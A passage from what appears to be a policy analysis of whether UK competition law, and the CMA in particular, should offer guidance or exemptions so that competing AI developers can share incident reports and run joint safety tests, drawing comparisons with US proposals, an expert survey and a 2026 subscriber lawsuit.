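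- **Review.** The CMA would do well to set a date for reconsidering the statement, perhaps after a year, because the AI market changes much faster than the NHS system for pricing medicines.

The suspension would be the hardest of these for the CMA to accept, because it limits what customers can buy. The cancer statement is not a precedent for it, since the payments there were meant to bring a treatment to patients.

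Developers would also have to show that they need the statement. The medicine companies were able to cite failed appraisals, and public bodies confirmed the figures. A group of AI developers might report that its members had considered twelve joint tests in two years, dropped five on legal advice, and later found flaws that two of those five would have exposed. The AI Security Institute could check those claims.

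The developers would find it harder to show that there is no regulatory solution, since Parliament could require the tests by law. As long as ministers reject such a duty, though, the developers can argue that voluntary cooperation is the only way to run the tests together.

Even a generous statement from the CMA would leave the consortium open to private claims. Only an order, either a block exemption or a public policy exclusion, could remove that risk in UK courts. But a statement is quicker to make and easier to correct, and the CMA might learn from a year's experience with one whether an order is worth making.

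A consortium that asks the CMA for assurance gives facts to an enforcement authority, which may share them with other authorities. On 25 February 2026 the UK and the EU signed an agreement that will allow their competition authorities to share information and use it as evidence, subject to confidentiality rules. Osborne Clarke reported in March that both sides still had to approve it. A consortium that also does business in the EU should check whether the agreement is in force, and what it covers, before it sends the CMA a full account of its plans.

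### Whether legal doubt is holding back safety work

Anthropic made its 2024 request for guidance to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on communications policy. Felstead quotes Anthropic's argument that clearer rules "would mitigate legal uncertainty and advance shared goals". In that request, Anthropic asked only to know where the limits were, not for permission to restrict competition.

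Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that legal doubt deters collaboration because an investigation has legal, financial and reputational consequences that a laboratory in a commercial race may not want to risk. He suggests this may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models in 2025.

This is possible, but developers also have commercial reasons to keep competitors away from an unreleased model, and clearer law would not remove those. Felstead's article gives no example of a laboratory abandoning a project because of competition law. Its argument is a sensible prediction of how cautious companies behave, but the CMA asks for evidence that businesses are being put off, and a prediction may not be enough.

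Felstead proposes several reforms to US law, including that Congress expand the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Under the Act, courts weigh the benefits of qualifying joint research against its harms, and successful claimants recover their actual loss instead of three times that amount. The Act excludes agreements that restrict output, but Felstead would allow them if they demonstrably reduced a risk, for instance after the discovery of a dangerous new capability, under a process that was transparent, limited in time and open to review.

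Congress could also extend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which already exempts sharing information about cyber threats from antitrust law. Without new legislation, the US authorities could restore and update the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. Laboratories could meanwhile ask the Department of Justice for a "business review", its opinion on a particular proposal.

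British law already provides some of this. The Research and Development Order exempts qualifying research from the prohibition, and the CMA's Horizontal Guidance covers many of the same topics as the withdrawn American guidelines. But the UK has no general competition exemption for sharing information about cyber threats, and no equivalent of a business review for AI safety. The case for more help from the CMA is therefore strongest for information exchange and for advice on individual projects.

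### Exemption, guidance or neither

In *The Bounds of Safety Cooperation*, published in November 2026 by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, antitrust experts answered a question about how the law should treat competing AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many welcomed guidance from the authorities. The question did not concern joint research or incident reports, so their answers are weaker evidence against a narrow exemption for sharing warnings.

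The experts gave different reasons. One thought the government should regulate AI directly, because the developers had shown that their own incentives would not make AI safe. Another preferred guidance because the authorities could amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress could repeal a law. A third wanted faster replies to requests for business reviews. At least one was willing to consider an exemption as well as guidance, and thought explicit coordination needed one or the other.

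Past cases support the sceptics. One expert recalled that industries have often set anticompetitive standards and called them safety measures. Another cited the US Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*, in which engineers had defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. In AI, large developers could sincerely support a standard that would exclude Elm and its downloadable model. Outsiders would struggle to judge the safety argument because the large developers hold most of the evidence.

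However, guidance can set limits as well as reassure companies, as the expert who raised the history acknowledged. Without the CMA's encouragement, careful companies may avoid joint safety work, while those that want to disguise a cartel as safety work do not need it. Written conditions also make a pretext easier to expose. If a statement protects incident reports but forbids any mention of launch dates, a group that exchanges dates has plainly broken its terms.

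This reply is convincing for information exchange, because the CMA can list what competitors may tell one another. It is much less convincing for an agreement to withhold models that score above 40 on a test of danger, because the restriction on competition is itself the safety measure. The CMA would have to decide whether 40 was a reasonable threshold or just one that suited Ash and Birch. Section 9 already requires the CMA to weigh benefits against restrictions, but choosing the number also takes technical knowledge, which section 9 does not provide.

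### What the American disputes reveal

Two developments in the United States show what AI companies have reason to fear and what protection is available. Both concern US law and would not decide a case under the UK Act.

On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. The claim is unproven, but the lawsuit shows that private claimants may sue while the authorities are still deciding their position, and that executives' public remarks can be enough to start a case. A CMA statement on incident reports would not prevent British subscribers from bringing a similar claim.

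The other development is the bill from senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, reports that it was said to have become part of a defence bill, but that AI legislation had little chance of progress before the end of the year. He describes the bill's exemption as covering the sharing of data on certain threats, so it would not obviously protect the coordinated slowdown that the subscribers complain of.

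OpenAI's existing work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind supports its position that safety work need not wait for an exemption, and weakens the claim that legal doubt prevents cooperation altogether. However, these are three of the world's largest developers, and they can afford legal advice that a company like Dene may not be able to buy. OpenAI's comparison with airlines is fair for accident reports and technical standards, but it would not help developers that wanted to agree on launch dates, just as it would not help airlines that wanted to agree on timetables.

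The authorities seem to want companies to come forward with details of possible safety collaborations. According to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, a senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about these collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

### The UK position since August 2026

Neither the CMA nor the government appears to have made a statement since August 2026 on whether competing developers may cooperate on safety. The CMA did, however, remind businesses that consumer protection law applies to personal AI agents when Meta launched one, Muse, in the UK on 24 November (CMA, 2026). Makers of these agents must give customers clear information and fair terms. The forum in which the CMA works with the data protection, financial and communications regulators had already written to ministers about such agents on 16 November.

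Ministers have concentrated on whether to legislate. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, did not want to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". The prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and then to develop a global code on AI's benefits and risks.

Competing developers could meet to work on that code, and a minister's invitation would not protect them from the Chapter I prohibition. The government could ask the CMA to publish, before the first meeting, a list of the safety matters that developers may discuss and the commercial matters they must avoid.

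The consortium does not have to wait for the code. It would probably get a more useful answer from the CMA by asking about one project than about AI safety in general. The incident database is the best candidate, because most of its contents would be of little commercial use to a rival. The members could send their own assessment, the blank incident report form, and an account of any warnings they had withheld on legal advice.
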